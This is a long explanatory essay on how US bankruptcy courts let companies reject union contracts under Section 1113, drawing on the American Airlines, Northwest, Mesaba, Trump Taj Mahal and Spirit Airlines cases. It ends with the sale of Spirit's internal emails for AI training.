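*Codesharing* lets an airline sell seats under its own flight number on another airline's flights. Pilots worry that it moves work to other companies. Lane accepted that American needed much more codesharing, because United and Delta had built bigger networks through mergers. But American's business plan described codesharing with particular airlines in particular markets, while the proposal would have let American do it anywhere. American said it could not predict what opportunities would arise over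 six years. Lane replied that unlimited flexibility would make the necessity requirement "a nullity".

American had even less to support its request on furloughs, or temporary layoffs. It could already furlough five times as many pilots as it planned to. The old contract also had an emergency exception, which American had used to furlough 2,900 pilots after the September 11, 2001 attacks. On August 15 Lane denied the motion because of these two items, but allowed American to return with a better proposal.

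The union's evidence suggested that the furlough change might save as little as $300,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the $370 million. So although New York courts follow the looser *Carey* standard, a company there can still lose over a change that would save it almost nothing. In *Royal Composing Room*, the Second Circuit had looked only at the total saving because the union refused to bargain. Lane also said he was judging the proposal as a whole, but he made American justify its main changes one at a time, which was closer to the *Royal Composing Room* dissent.

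### Twenty days later

The pilots' union called the ruling a "rare chapter 11 victory for labor", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Robert Mann, an airline analyst, told FlightGlobal that fixing the two items would not change the economics of the restructured company.

American filed its new motion two days after the ruling. According to Lane (2012), in *In re AMR Corp*, the company had dropped its furlough request, limited codesharing to certain partners, and tied it to how much flying American did itself. American had already offered the pilots these codesharing terms in July. The union did not object to either revision. Skift (2012) reported that American could still save more than $300 million a year on pilots if it won.

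The pilots' union drew its best new argument from the other employees' settlements. After the trial, American had offered all three unions deals based on a 17 percent cut, and the flight attendants and ground workers had accepted. American then put the lower figure into its business plan. The pilots asked how a 20 percent cut could still be necessary. Scaled proportionally, a 17 percent cut would have cost them about $315 million a year instead of $370 million.

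Lane would not consider the 17 percent figure, because a federal rule of evidence generally keeps settlement offers out of court. He reasoned that if a union could use a company's compromise against it, companies would stop offering compromises. Cadwalader's *AMR Update* (2012), a law firm's summary, adds that he would have ruled the same way even if the figure had been admissible, since a difference of three percentage points did not defeat the motion. On September 4, he let American reject the contract.

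The rule protects bargaining, which is what Section 1113 is mainly for, but it also excluded some of the best evidence of how much American needed. A figure in a company's own plan is a better guide to what it thinks would be enough than its opening demand, which is an argument. Under the Third Circuit's stricter reading of "necessary", a gap of about $55 million a year would have been harder to dismiss.

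### What the pilots finally accepted

The pilots had already rejected one settlement that summer, by a vote of 4,600 to 2,935, according to ABI's *American Airlines Pilots Reject Tentative Contract*. The offer included raises and a 13.5 percent stake in the reorganized company. Before the vote, a lawyer for the unsecured creditors warned pilots that they would lose the stake if they voted no, according to ABI's *AMR Creditor Lawyer Said to Warn Pilots on Contract Vote*.

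On December 7 the pilots approved, by 5,490 votes to 1,951, a six-year contract that still gave them the same 13.5 percent stake. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by Pilots at American Airlines* reported that analysts valued the stake at $100,000 or more per pilot. The contract raised pay by 4 percent at once and 2 percent a year after that, with an adjustment in the third year to match other large airlines. In return, American could give more flying to regional jets and partner airlines, according to AviationPros' *American Airlines pilots ratify union contract*.

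The stake worked somewhat like a snap-back, except that a fall in the share price could wipe some of it out.

It is hard to tell how much the September ruling influenced the December vote. In the summer, a pilot who voted no still had the old contract, at least until Lane ruled. By December that contract was gone, and a no vote meant working under whatever terms the company set. But American was also under pressure from widespread delays and cancellations in late September and early October, which it blamed on the pilots. The union denied organizing a slowdown. Many pilots also had a new reason to vote yes. Brown, in *AMR pilots ratify new labor contract*, quoted a union spokesman who called the deal "a bridge to a merger with US Airways".

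### Mesaba, a small airline with one customer

Mesaba Aviation's position was much more urgent when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2005. It carried passengers from small airports to Northwest Airlines' hubs, and nearly all its income came from Northwest. According to the order of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota, the trouble started in August 2005, when Mesaba signed a ten-year contract that covered all its flying for Northwest. Mesaba's managers expected Northwest to go bankrupt, and hoped that a single contract would stop it from keeping the profitable flights and dropping the rest.

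Northwest filed for Chapter 11 about two weeks later. Around the same time, it withheld $36 million it owed Mesaba, almost as much as the $37.1 million Mesaba's parent company had just put into the business. It also announced that it would take back many of Mesaba's planes and would not deliver 13 of the 15 new jets it had promised. When the hearing on Mesaba's union contracts ended six months later, Northwest still had not asked to reject its agreement with Mesaba.

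Mesaba lost income while Northwest took its time deciding, yet it still owed its own workers their full contract wages. Those workers had protection that Mesaba lacked, but they depended on the same income from Northwest.

Mesaba asked for a 19.4 percent cut in labor costs. It also asked for six-year contracts, a year longer than the term the Third Circuit had criticized in the steel case. Its dispatchers settled in January 2006, on the condition that the pilots, flight attendants and mechanics take similar cuts before theirs began. Those three groups went to a hearing that took up most of four weeks. The judge denied Mesaba's motion on May 18.

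One failing was that Mesaba had kept its financial model from the unions. The model was a spreadsheet program that estimated the company's finances under different assumptions, such as the number of planes it would fly. According to passages that Lane quoted six years later, the judge considered a working copy to be standard in the industry and necessary for evaluating the proposal. A printout gives results only for the assumptions the company chose, but with a working copy a union can find out how much smaller the cut would be if, say, Mesaba kept ten more planes. The judge expected Mesaba only to share the analyses it already had, not to carry out new ones for the unions.

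American handled a similar request more carefully. It held a two-day meeting where its experts ran seven scenarios the union had chosen, though it did not give the pilots a copy of its staffing model. The union later received written results for only three of the scenarios because American had posted the wrong document. Lane accepted this as an honest mistake, since the union's lawyers and advisers had already viewed almost 32,000 pages of other material.

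Mesaba's workers had less success challenging the size of the cut. The bankruptcy judge acknowledged that the cut would be "an utter horror" for flight attendants with less than five years' service, but Lane later cited the case for the rule that hardship is not enough to defeat a proposal. A federal district court agreed later in 2006 that the 19.4 percent cut and the six-year term were necessary. It also held that Mesaba had not acted in bad faith by refusing to bargain over them, though it reversed the bankruptcy court on other points.

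### Denials and deadlines

Both airlines lost over problems they could fix. Mesaba could hand over its model, and American could drop a furlough clause it hardly needed. Another bankruptcy judge in New York had recently turned down the bakery company Hostess on similarly narrow grounds. JD Supra's *Court Denies American Airlines’ Motion to Reject CBAs* concluded that the American and Hostess rulings left the unions with few options. American's pilots did gain something from the denial, since they kept their furlough protection and got limits on codesharing. But once a judge has accepted the total saving, the union has little hope of reducing it in the next round.

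For this reason, unions often do better to settle before the ruling, and judges encourage them to. After American's trial, Lane had until June 22 to rule. ABI's *Bankruptcy Judge Urges American Unions to Negotiate Deal* reported that he was ready to meet that deadline but would rather not rule. "You're all still stuck with each other," he told the two sides. They agreed to give him more time, and two of the three unions used it to reach deals at the lower 17 percent figure.

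The company has to bargain as well, but mostly over how to reach its total. In a 2006 ruling on Comair, a regional airline that Delta owned, Judge Adlai Hardin wrote that a company does not negotiate in good faith if it insists throughout that its first proposal is non-negotiable. In a later Comair ruling, he added that a judge tests only the company's proposal and does not choose between it and the union's. Lane applied both ideas to American, which had insisted on saving $370 million but was willing to consider other ways of doing so.

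### How cuts spread from one airline to the next

Hardin also made the main argument for looking at rivals' contracts, that a company cannot reorganize successfully if it cannot compete. The comparison helps a judge because it depends less on the company's own forecasts. It can also protect workers, as it did when American could not name another network carrier with unlimited codesharing.

But the test allows one airline's pay cuts to justify the next airline's. Suppose five airlines all pay their pilots $100 an hour. One goes bankrupt and cuts pay to $80. Three others now have a cheaper competitor, and over the next few years they also go through bankruptcy and cut pay to $80. The fifth airline hasn't given anyone a raise, but it now pays 25 percent more than its rivals. If it files for bankruptcy, it can truthfully tell the judge that its contract is out of line with the industry.

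An expert for American Airlines testified that United, Delta, Northwest and US Airways had each entered bankruptcy with labor costs near the top of the industry and left with costs near the bottom. American's workers had made large concessions in 2003, but Judge Lane held that only the current contract mattered. The ground workers' union complained that the same 20 percent cut for every work group was unfair to its members, whose pay was already closer to the industry norm.

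In principle, the comparison should also push wages up as rivals recover. The pilots argued that this was already happening, citing a new contract at Delta in July 2012. Lane was not persuaded, because some of this evidence had come too late and it did not compare costs across the whole industry. More generally, a judge compares contracts on one date, which may fall after the rivals' cuts and before their raises, while the new terms can last six years. American's pilots solved this problem by bargaining for the pay adjustment in their third year.

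### Cuts under threat or jobs saved

Vail, in *Labor Tension Rising at American Airlines, As Bankruptcy Judge OKs Union Busting*, presented the union view that American had used the threat of bankruptcy to force concessions from its workers. Good evidence supports this view. American had nearly $5 billion in cash when it asked to reject the contracts, so it was not about to close. The pilots approved a settlement only after losing their old contract, and a union officer told them there was a limit to what they could achieve in bankruptcy.

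Some of American's pilots also lost a promise the company had made in 1983, when it was in financial trouble. Its pilots had accepted lower pay and benefits, and in return American promised those hired before November of that year that it would never reduce the pay and pensions they had agreed to. McMahon (2014), in *In re AMR Corporation*, held that the promise ended with the contract that contained it. She acknowledged that this made the guarantees "less than permanent in practice".

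In American's view, the cuts preserved a business with about 65,000 active employees. The airline could not keep losing $1 billion a year forever, as the union admitted. It also ran short of unpledged property to borrow against, and it said it needed a reserve of about 20 percent of its yearly revenue in case fuel prices jumped or fewer people flew. The evidence supports American's need for lower costs, but it does not show that the airline would have shut down without the full 20 percent cut. The claim that cuts saved jobs is more convincing for Mesaba, which was losing planes and had one customer that was not paying its bills.

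Later events supported both sides. American merged with US Airways in December 2013, as the pilots had wanted. Lane had been right that there was no merger to consider in 2012, and a union expert had conceded that United and Delta cut their labor costs before they merged. But the pilots had been right that American was heading toward a merger. In January 2015, Fortune's *American Airlines pilots union agrees to 23% pay rise* (2015) reported that they were about to vote on a contract with an immediate 23% raise. A company could cite the raise as proof that the cuts had made the airline healthy enough to pay more. A union could answer that the cuts should not have been set for six years, since the airline could afford the raise less than two and a half years after Lane let it reject the old contract.

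## What the union has left after rejection

When Judge Lane let American reject its pilots' contract in 2012, the pilots could keep bargaining but had little leverage. A union in that position can try to pressure the company by striking or by filing a claim for the pay and benefits its members have lost. Workers in most industries can strike, but courts disagree about the claim. For airline workers in the New York courts, where American had filed, rulings in Northwest Airlines' earlier bankruptcy had largely closed off both options.

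### Why most workers can strike

Many union contracts contain a no-strike clause, in which workers promise not to strike while the contract lasts in return for the wages the company promises. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a union's freedom to strike depends largely on whether it has made that promise. Judge Walker explained in *In Re Northwest Airlines Corporation* (2007) that rejection frees a union to strike because the no-strike clause ends with the rest of the contract.

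The company will also have trouble getting a court to stop the strike. The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 bars federal courts from forbidding most strikes. In a 1976 case involving the supermarket chain Bohack, the Second Circuit held that the ban applies to bankruptcy judges too, even when a strike might do irreparable harm to the estate.

Strikes against bankrupt companies have had very different results. *Rejection of Collective Bargaining Agreements in Chapter 11* describes one at Briggs Transportation, which cut wages and benefits after a judge approved rejection. Members of the Teamsters union, which represented 300 of its employees, struck within a week, and two days later the company withdrew the cuts. Wilson Foods cut pay from $10.69 an hour to $6.50 without waiting for a judge. After a strike of less than a month, it settled at $8.00, which restored a little over a third of the cut.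 Continental's strikers failed to get their contracts back. At IML Freight, workers struck after a judge let the company reject 33 contracts, and the company went into liquidation.

Those four disputes arose under the earlier law, but the steelworkers at Wheeling-Pittsburgh struck in the same way under Section 1113. The article counts ten strikes that followed a rejection or a breach by a bankrupt company, against 35 successful rejections. The strike rate after rejection was lower than that comparison suggests, because several of the ten strikes were over missed payments rather than a rejection. Strikers can also lose their jobs, as IML's workers did, so a company may doubt that the union will call a strike.

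### Northwest's flight attendants vote no twice

The Railway Labor Act covers airline workers, and before 2006 apparently no court had decided whether they could strike after a rejection. Northwest, then the fifth-largest US airline, filed for bankruptcy in September 2005 and by November was losing about $4 million a day. It wanted to save $195 million a year on its 9,000 flight attendants.

Bankruptcy judge Allan Gropper recounted in *In re Northwest Airlines Corporation* that much of the bargaining was over whether to save the money through lower pay or cheaper staff. Northwest had first proposed to hire abroad up to 75 percent of the flight attendants on its foreign routes. By February 2006 it was asking for 30 percent and a 19.2 percent pay cut. The union's leaders preferred to protect the jobs, so on March 1 they accepted a 21 percent pay cut and other reductions, and Northwest dropped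 most of its demands on outsourcing and foreign hiring.

The members voted that deal down by four to one. On June 29, Gropper allowed Northwest to reject the old contract. The airline wanted to impose its February proposal, but he limited it to the March 1 terms and gave the two sides another 14 days to bargain.

By then the flight attendants were choosing a new union, the Association of Flight Attendants, which took over on July 7. It bargained for ten days without a break and reached another deal. The members had only ten or twelve days to vote, and on July 31 they rejected that deal too, by 55 to 45 percent. Northwest imposed the March 1 terms the same day.

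The union responded by giving 15 days' notice of a campaign called CHAOS, for "Create Havoc Around Our System". Flight attendants would walk out for short periods, sometimes all together and sometimes only at particular airports or gates. Passengers would stop trusting the schedule, and Northwest would have little chance to bring in replacements. Northwest carried 130,000 passengers a day and was the only airline serving 23 US cities. Evidence at the hearing suggested that the campaign might push it into liquidation.

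### Why the bankruptcy judge would not stop the strike

Mediation under the Railway Labor Act can last as long as the National Mediation Board chooses. If the board decides mediation has failed, a 30-day cooling-off period normally follows. Until this process ends, the airline must keep the existing terms (the *status quo*) and the union may not strike.

Gropper (2006), in *Northwest Airlines Corp. v. Ass'n of Flight Attendants-CWA*, thought the two restraints depended on each other. Section 1113 had allowed Northwest to change the terms before mediation ended. Because Northwest had used that power, it could not require the union to continue "almost endless" bargaining while its members worked under the new terms. Gropper added that he might have stopped the strike if the union had called it before Northwest acted, or if Northwest had restored the old terms.

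But the judge refused the union's request to replace the March terms with those of the July deal, because the union was planning to damage an airline that he had found needed the savings. He wrote that he might lack the power to stop CHAOS, but he did not have to "reward it".

District Judge Victor Marrero reversed the decision on the strike. He reasoned that Northwest had not changed the status quo unilaterally, so the Act still required both sides to finish its procedures. He ordered the flight attendants not to strike, and their union appealed to the Second Circuit.

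### How the Second Circuit reached its ruling

In March 2007, all three appeals judges upheld Marrero's order, but for different reasons from his. Rejecting an ordinary contract is a breach, but Walker, writing for the majority, first held that rejecting a union contract under Section 1113 *abrogates* it, meaning that the contract ceases to exist without any breach. His main reason was that a company using Section 1113 can put new terms in place, and it could not follow both those terms and the old contract. He also thought a breach would leave the union free to strike or seek damages, which he believed Congress had not intended.

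Walker next held that the status quo had ended along with the contract. The Railway Labor Act protects working conditions "as embodied in agreements", and there was no longer an agreement. So Northwest did not violate the status quo rules when it imposed its own terms.

The same rules normally kept the flight attendants from striking during mediation, but Walker relied on a separate duty in the Act. It requires both sides to "exert every reasonable effort" to make agreements, even when no contract exists. Walker concluded that an immediate strike would violate this duty because the union had not tried to persuade its members that Northwest needed concessions and had not sought the mediation board's help.

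He acknowledged that the duty was not fully equal. In two earlier cases about an airline and a newly chosen union, the Second Circuit had let the airline change working conditions as long as it did not bargain in bad faith, but had not let the union strike. Northwest still had to negotiate, and if it refused to bargain in good faith, the union could ask for a court order of its own.

This was hard on the flight attendants. Gropper, who had followed the talks for months, found that their new union had bargained around the clock and reached a deal within the time Northwest set, which the members narrowly rejected in a hurried vote. Walker treated that rejection largely as the union's failure. He also declined to decide how much more the union had to do before it could strike. The ruling therefore delayed a strike rather than permanently banning it, but a delay can help the company a great deal.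 A strike is most dangerous to an airline while it is short of cash and trying to win over creditors, and a union that has to wait may not be able to strike until that period has passed.

Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed that the strike was unlawful but disagreed with Walker's reasoning. Walker held that the flight attendants had lost the protection of the status quo because Northwest had ended their contract. "I could not possibly explain this to the flight attendants," Jacobs wrote. He thought the status quo continued after the contract ended, because Congress had designed it to keep terms in place whatever the contract provided.

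Jacobs thought Northwest had nevertheless obeyed the Act, which forbids only *unilateral* changes. The airline had to make a proposal, bargain over it and satisfy a judge before it could change anything. Jacobs called this process "collective bargaining on wheels". Because Northwest had met its status quo obligation, the union was still bound by the same obligation and could not strike.

The union objected that Gropper had only permitted the new terms and that Northwest alone had decided to impose them. Jacobs answered that the airline's managers owed a duty to its creditors and could hardly have turned down savings that a judge had found necessary. His reasoning avoids the odd result that a company could escape its obligations by ending the contract that created them. But it strains the meaning of "unilateral" by excluding terms that the flight attendants had voted against by four to one.

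The disagreement also affected the flight attendants' claim for money. Jacobs saw no need to decide whether Northwest had breached the contract, but the majority decided the question, so Northwest could use the ruling against the claim.

### Can the union claim damages?

Section 1113 does not repeat Section 365's rule that rejection is a breach, and it does not mention damages. *Collective Bargaining Agreements and the Bankruptcy Code*, by Updike and Bagby, two lawyers at Cadwalader, a firm that represented Northwest, describes the resulting confusion by contrasting two bankruptcy court rulings from 1992. A Tennessee court held in Blue Diamond Coal's case that a union has no claim, because judges may not add a remedy that Congress left out. An Illinois court, in Moline's case, thought Congress had forgotten to include a remedy and used Section 365 to fill the gap. However, Moline had dropped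 its contract without a judge's permission, so its case did not settle what happens after a lawful rejection.

Updike and Bagby argued that Congress left damages out on purpose. In 1984 the National Bankruptcy Conference sent Senator Thurmond a draft law on union contracts and suggested that Congress state on the record that rejection would still be a breach and give rise to a claim. Congress never did so. But the same letter explained that the breach rule would apply unless the law provided otherwise, which suggests that at least some experts expected silence to preserve damages. The letter is not strong evidence for the unions either, because the draft would have amended Section 365, and Congress wrote a separate section instead. The negotiators finished the law in a hurry and may not have thought about damages at all.

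There is also a practical argument against damages. The district court that upheld the *Blue Diamond* ruling reasoned that if a company truly needs to cut wages, a claim for those wages would make its reorganization fail. But this would be a general unsecured claim, so the company would usually pay only part of it. Updike and Bagby accepted this but thought even a reduced payment might cause some companies to fail.

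The Second Circuit's position in *Northwest* fits awkwardly with its own test for rejection. In *Carey*, it had told judges weighing the equities to consider the claims workers could make for breach of contract. If workers have no such claims, the judge should presumably count their loss as wholly uncompensated, which ought to make rejection harder to approve.

### The $1.2 billion claim

The flight attendants' union filed a $1.2 billion claim, based mainly on five years of the concessions Northwest was seeking. Gropper (2007) disallowed the claim in *In Re Northwest Airlines Corp* after the Second Circuit's ruling. He had considered the question open until then, but he reasoned that if Northwest had not breached the contract, it owed no damages for ending it. He also denied the union damages for the temporary cuts earlier in the case.

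The union separately asked Gropper to reconsider the rejection because Northwest's finances had improved. He refused, holding that rejection under Section 1113 is final. He pointed out that the improvement came partly from the labor savings, and that the imposed terms gave the flight attendants a share of future profits.

Northwest was still willing to give the flight attendants a general unsecured claim of at least $182 million, but only if they ratified a new contract. The union reported that such claims were selling for 80 to 95 cents on the dollar, because investors expected creditors to recover most of their money. At those prices the claim was worth between $146 million and $173 million, or roughly $16,000 to $19,000 for each flight attendant. Northwest's other unions had received claims as part of their settlements and sold some of them to pay their members in cash.

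Northwest could therefore offer the flight attendants the claim in return for a deal. If the law had treated rejection as a breach, they would have had a claim without agreeing to anything, and Northwest would have had to offer something more for their votes.

### After *Northwest*

The same bankruptcy court considered damages again in American's case. On December 10, 2018, it ruled on claims by Local 514 of the Transport Workers Union (U.S. Bankruptcy Court, S.D. New York, *In Re*, 2018). The court denied the union damages for rejection, according to Global Insolvency's *Court Denies AMR Union's Rejection Damages Claims* (2018).

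Five months later, the Supreme Court gave unions a new argument when it held in *Mission Product* that rejecting a contract is a breach. Cohen, Weiss and Simon, a law firm that had represented the pilots' union in the Northwest strike case, pointed out that the Court had referred to rejection of "any contract". The firm also noted that Congress used "reject" in both Section 365 and Section 1113, and that "abrogate" does not appear in Section 1113.

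A company can fairly reply that *Mission Product* was about Section 365, which expressly makes rejection a breach. But Walker's reasoning also has a weak point. He distinguished union contracts mainly on the ground that Section 1113 lets a company impose new terms, yet he conceded in a footnote that the section does not clearly grant this power. He assumed the power existed because neither side had appealed on that point. If Section 1113 only allows a company to stop performing, as Section 365 does, there is much less reason to treat the two kinds of rejection differently.

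Courts outside New York, Connecticut and Vermont do not have to follow the Second Circuit. The First Circuit remarked in *Almac's* that the breach rule in Section 365 still appeared to cover union contracts, though it did not have to decide the point.

Congress could settle the matter with one sentence of legislation. A 2007 House bill would have declared rejection of a union contract a breach. In April 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley and four colleagues introduced the *Protecting Employees and Retirees in Business Bankruptcies Act of 2025*. It would require a reorganization plan to provide for damages for a rejected union contract, or for other payments that the company had negotiated with the union.

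### What rejection costs the company

Strikes and damages also affect the bargaining that takes place before a judge rules. A company deciding whether to settle has to compare the union's offer with what it would gain from rejection, after subtracting the expected cost:

Expected cost of rejection = (chance of a strike × loss from a strike) + (damages claim × share of such claims that the company pays)

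The foundry in the earlier example wanted to save $4 million a year. Suppose its contract has two years left, so rejection would save $8 million. Suppose also that rejection carries a 30 percent chance of a strike that would cost the foundry $10 million, which is an expected loss of $3 million. The union would also have a claim for $8 million, and at 10 cents on the dollar the foundry would pay $800,000. Rejection is then worth $4.2 million to the foundry. If the union offers concessions worth $6 million over the two years, the foundry should accept.

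If the workers cannot strike and have no claim, rejection is worth the full $8 million to the foundry, so it does better to refuse the $6 million offer and go to court. The only remaining risk is that the judge will refuse the request. The offer would be the better choice only if the chance of refusal were more than one in four, and judges refused none of the requests in Dawson's study of large companies.

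The claim puts less direct pressure on the managers than a strike does, because much of its cost falls on other creditors, who have to share with the union whatever the company can pay. But those creditors can press the managers to settle. If the union could neither strike nor bring a claim, the managers and creditors would have little reason to offer the workers more than the judge requires.

Northwest's flight attendants were close to that position after the 2007 rulings. Gropper had protected them from the February proposal by holding the airline to the March 1 terms. But no court had yet barred them from striking when he made that decision, and their union had warned him that the February terms would lead to a strike.

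## Where the protection ends: retirees, sales, liquidation and expired contracts

Northwest's flight attendants ended up with little, but Section 1113 had given them several months of bargaining and a hearing. Retirees and workers whose employer is being sold or closed may not get even that. Retirees cannot strike and often have no union, and the workers may soon have no employer to bargain with.

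### Retirees

When the steelmaker LTV filed under Chapter 11 in July 1986, it stopped paying for the health and life insurance of about 78,000 retirees. LTV argued that the insurance was an old debt, because the retirees had done their work years earlier, and that bankruptcy law stops a company from paying old debts while its case is pending. Steelworkers at its Indiana Harbor mill soon went on strike, and LTV got the court's permission to resume the payments. Congress passed a stopgap law that autumn, and in 1988 it added Section 1114 to the Bankruptcy Code.

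Under Section 1114, a company that wants to cut retirees' medical, disability or death benefits must follow most of the steps in Section 1113. Until the judge rules or the retirees' representative agrees, the company must keep paying the benefits, and what it owes ranks as an administrative expense. Suppose a retiree's insurance costs $6,000 a year and the case lasts two years. If the $12,000 were an ordinary unsecured claim paid at 10 cents on the dollar, the retiree would get $1,200, probably long after needing it. Under Section 1114, the company pays the full $12,000 as the bills fall due.

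Congress also dealt with who speaks for retirees, the issue on which Century Brass had lost. According to the Congressional Research Service, the union that signed the contract represents the retirees it covers, unless the union declines or the court finds that someone else should. For retirees outside any union contract, such as former office staff, the court appoints a committee of retirees when the company wants to cut their benefits, so they don't each have to fight the company alone. The committee can hire lawyers at the estate's expense.

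Section 1114 does not cover pensions, which a separate federal insurer covers, and it cannot make a failed company keep paying benefits. LTV went bankrupt again in December 2000 and shut its mills a year later. Its retirees lost their health insurance in the spring of 2002.

### When the company is sold

Many Chapter 11 cases end with a sale of the business. The Code allows a company to sell its property free of most claims, so the buyer can acquire the factories without taking on most of the debts. Under *NLRB v. Burns*, a 1972 Supreme Court decision, a buyer that draws most of its workforce from the seller's union employees generally has to bargain with their union, but it does not have to honor the old contract.

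Unions try to fill this gap with a *successor clause*, in which the employer promises not to sell a plant unless the buyer accepts the union contract or negotiates a new one. The clause binds only the seller, but a seller in Chapter 11 needs a judge's permission to escape it. Getting permission takes time, so a buyer in a hurry may prefer to make a deal with the union.

Bethlehem Steel's contract with the United Steelworkers included a clause of this kind when the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2001. International Steel Group, which the investor Wilbur Ross had formed to buy LTV's closed mills, negotiated a new contract with the Steelworkers, who accepted fewer jobs and much looser job categories. It then bought Bethlehem's assets in May 2003 for about $1.5 billion.

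The buyer did not take on Bethlehem's pension plan or its retiree insurance. The federal pension insurer took over the plan and became responsible for about $3.7 billion of its shortfall. Health and life insurance for about 95,000 retirees and dependents ended on March 31, 2003. The new labor contract set up a fund for retirees' medical costs, but its funding depended on the buyer's profits.

The buyer needed experienced steelworkers to run the mills, which gave the active workers bargaining power that the retirees lacked. Section 1114 had kept the retirees' insurance going for about 17 months of the bankruptcy, but it could not make a buyer take over the cost.

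A successor clause also stops protecting workers if a judge lets the company reject the contract that contains it. Walter Energy, an Alabama coal company, had promised its miners that any buyer would take on their contract. In 2015 the lenders who wanted to buy its mines refused to take it on. Walter was running out of money and had no other buyer for the mines as a working business, and the bankruptcy judge approved rejection. A successor clause is therefore most useful when there are several bidders, or when the only bidder badly needs the workers.

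### When the contract has expired

After a union contract expires, the National Labor Relations Act requires the employer to keep most of its terms in place, usually including wages and benefits, until it reaches a new agreement or bargains to impasse. Because this duty comes from the statute and not from a contract still in force, it raises the question of whether a company can use Section 1113 to escape it.

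The question arose at the Trump Taj Mahal, an Atlantic City casino. Its owner, Trump Entertainment Resorts, which Donald Trump had founded but no longer ran, filed for bankruptcy on September 9, 2014. Its contract with the casino workers' union expired five days later. The company asked to reject the contract on September 26, and the bankruptcy court granted the request in October. In January 2016 the Third Circuit upheld the decision, holding that a company can use Section 1113 to reject the terms that continue after a contract expires.

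UNITE HERE Local 54's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, argued that there was no agreement left to reject. Congress had written "collective bargaining agreement", which the union called a term of art with a settled meaning. In 1984 the Fourth Circuit had held, under the older Section 365, that a company could not reject duties that labor law imposed on it. The union also argued that bankruptcy judges were taking over the work of the National Labor Relations Board, which normally decides whether an employer has bargained enough.

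The union's reading fits the words of the statute better. The subsection on emergency cuts, for example, applies only while the contract "continues in effect", which suggests that Congress had unexpired contracts in mind. The Third Circuit thought this approach "hyper-technical" and relied on the purpose of Chapter 11. On the union's reading, a company could ask a judge for relief a week before its contract expired but not a week after, even if it was just as close to failing.

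But the second company could still cut costs by bargaining to impasse and then imposing its final offer, without proving to anyone that the cuts were necessary. In that respect the union was asking for less protection than Section 1113 gives. This route is slow and risky for the company. The Board may decide much later that the two sides were not really at impasse, and then the company owes back pay. A company short of cash will usually prefer a judge who has to rule within weeks.

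The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Local 54 went on strike in July 2016, largely over the lost health insurance. The casino closed that October, and nearly 3,000 people lost their jobs.

### When the company closes

Section 1113 does not apply in a Chapter 7 liquidation, so the trustee can reject a union contract under the ordinary rules.

Large companies often close without leaving Chapter 11, however. Eckhardt's *Court Approves Spirit Airlines Wind-Down Procedures* reports that when Spirit shut down in 2026, its lawyer told the court that every company of its size and complexity had liquidated that way. Section 1113 still applies in these liquidations, but its central test makes little sense, because a company that is closing cannot show that a change is "necessary to permit the reorganization". Some courts have therefore read "reorganization" broadly. In *Family Snacks* (2001),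 an appeals panel in the Eighth Circuit held that the word could include a sale of the company's assets.

On that reading, the judge asks what the sale or shutdown requires. The company still has to make a proposal and meet with the union, which may help the union negotiate severance or pay for unused vacation. But it is hard to see how a union could defeat the request, since a business with no future income cannot pay future wages.

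### Spirit's pilots make a deal

Spirit's workers had made concessions before the airline closed. Spirit filed for bankruptcy in August 2025, for the second time in a year, and told its unions it would use Section 1113 if it had to. In November the flight attendants' union, AFA-CWA, announced a tentative deal, which its *Spirit Bankruptcy Update* (2025) said would spare members "the worst of the bankruptcy proceedings".

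The pilots agreed to an 8 percent pay cut and let Spirit cut its retirement contributions from 16 to 8 percent of pay. Oladipo reported for Reuters that both unions' deals had snap-backs timed for when Spirit expected to be profitable again. The Air Line Pilots Association's page *Spirit Airlines* gives the details of the pilots' deal. The cuts began on January 1, 2026. Pay would return to its old level in two steps, in August 2028 and January 2029, and retirement contributions by July 2029. The pilots kept their work rules, won limits on further demands, and received a general unsecured claim of $278 million, or about $107,000 for each of 2,600 pilots if they shared it equally. They approved the deal with 82 percent in favor.

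This was a fairly good bargain under Section 1113. The pilots had the snap-back that Wheeling-Pittsburgh's workers lacked and the kind of claim that Northwest's flight attendants lost. FlightGlobal's *Spirit pilots and flight attendants agree to pay cuts* reported that the airline estimated the two groups' concessions would save $100 million a year.

Then fuel prices rose sharply during the US war with Iran, and a proposed $500 million government investment fell through. Spirit stopped flying on May 2, 2026, four months after the pay cuts began and more than two years before the first restoration date. ALPA's *Shutdown Information* told pilots that the airline no longer had a seniority list to maintain for recalls because it did not intend to fly again.

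Spirit therefore never needed a ruling on whether deeper cuts were necessary. Judge Sean Lane, who had decided American's case, approved the shutdown within a week. Spirit Aviation Holdings' *Notice of Hearing on Motion of the Debtors* (2026) records that his order also allowed the company to change or end its employee programs. The pilots' contract remained useful mainly as a basis for claims. In July, ALPA said in its *SPA Custodian Update* (2026) that it would file claims for everything the contract entitled pilots to, including unpaid wages, bonuses, vacation and sick pay.

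### A high rank with too little money

Those claims should rank as administrative expenses, like other pay earned during the case. Bloomberg Government's *Spirit Layoff Suit Puts Spotlight on Labor Rights in Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that claims over layoffs without the required 60 days' notice rank the same way if the layoffs come after the bankruptcy filing. A former Spirit employee has sued on that basis on behalf of a proposed class of about 17,000 people. Spirit's lawyer replied that the company had "either zero or virtually no" liability, because the law excuses a failing company when giving notice would have ruined its chance of raising money.

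Even if the workers win, Spirit may be unable to pay them. Octus' *Spirit Seeks Approval of Wind-Down Plan After Ceasing Operations* reported that the airline could not commit to paying all its administrative expenses in full. The lenders who had financed the bankruptcy were supplying up to $125 million more for the shutdown. In return, Spirit had to put any cash beyond the shutdown budget and a $10 million cushion toward repaying their loan. The budget covered wages for the roughly 150 people still working, but the thousands Spirit had laid off had to file claims and wait.

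The pilots' $278 million claim ranks lower still. It will be worth nothing unless Spirit first pays its administrative expenses in full. Northwest's unions could sell similar claims only because investors expected that airline to recover. The usual compensation for concessions in bankruptcy therefore depends on the future of the company that asked for them, as the workers' jobs already do.

### The unions and Spirit's data

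Spirit's remaining property included its employees' emails and chats. In August 2026 Google won an auction for the airline's internal data with a bid of $10 million. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported that the collection held about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, which Google was expected to use to train AI language models. The sale did not include passenger profiles.

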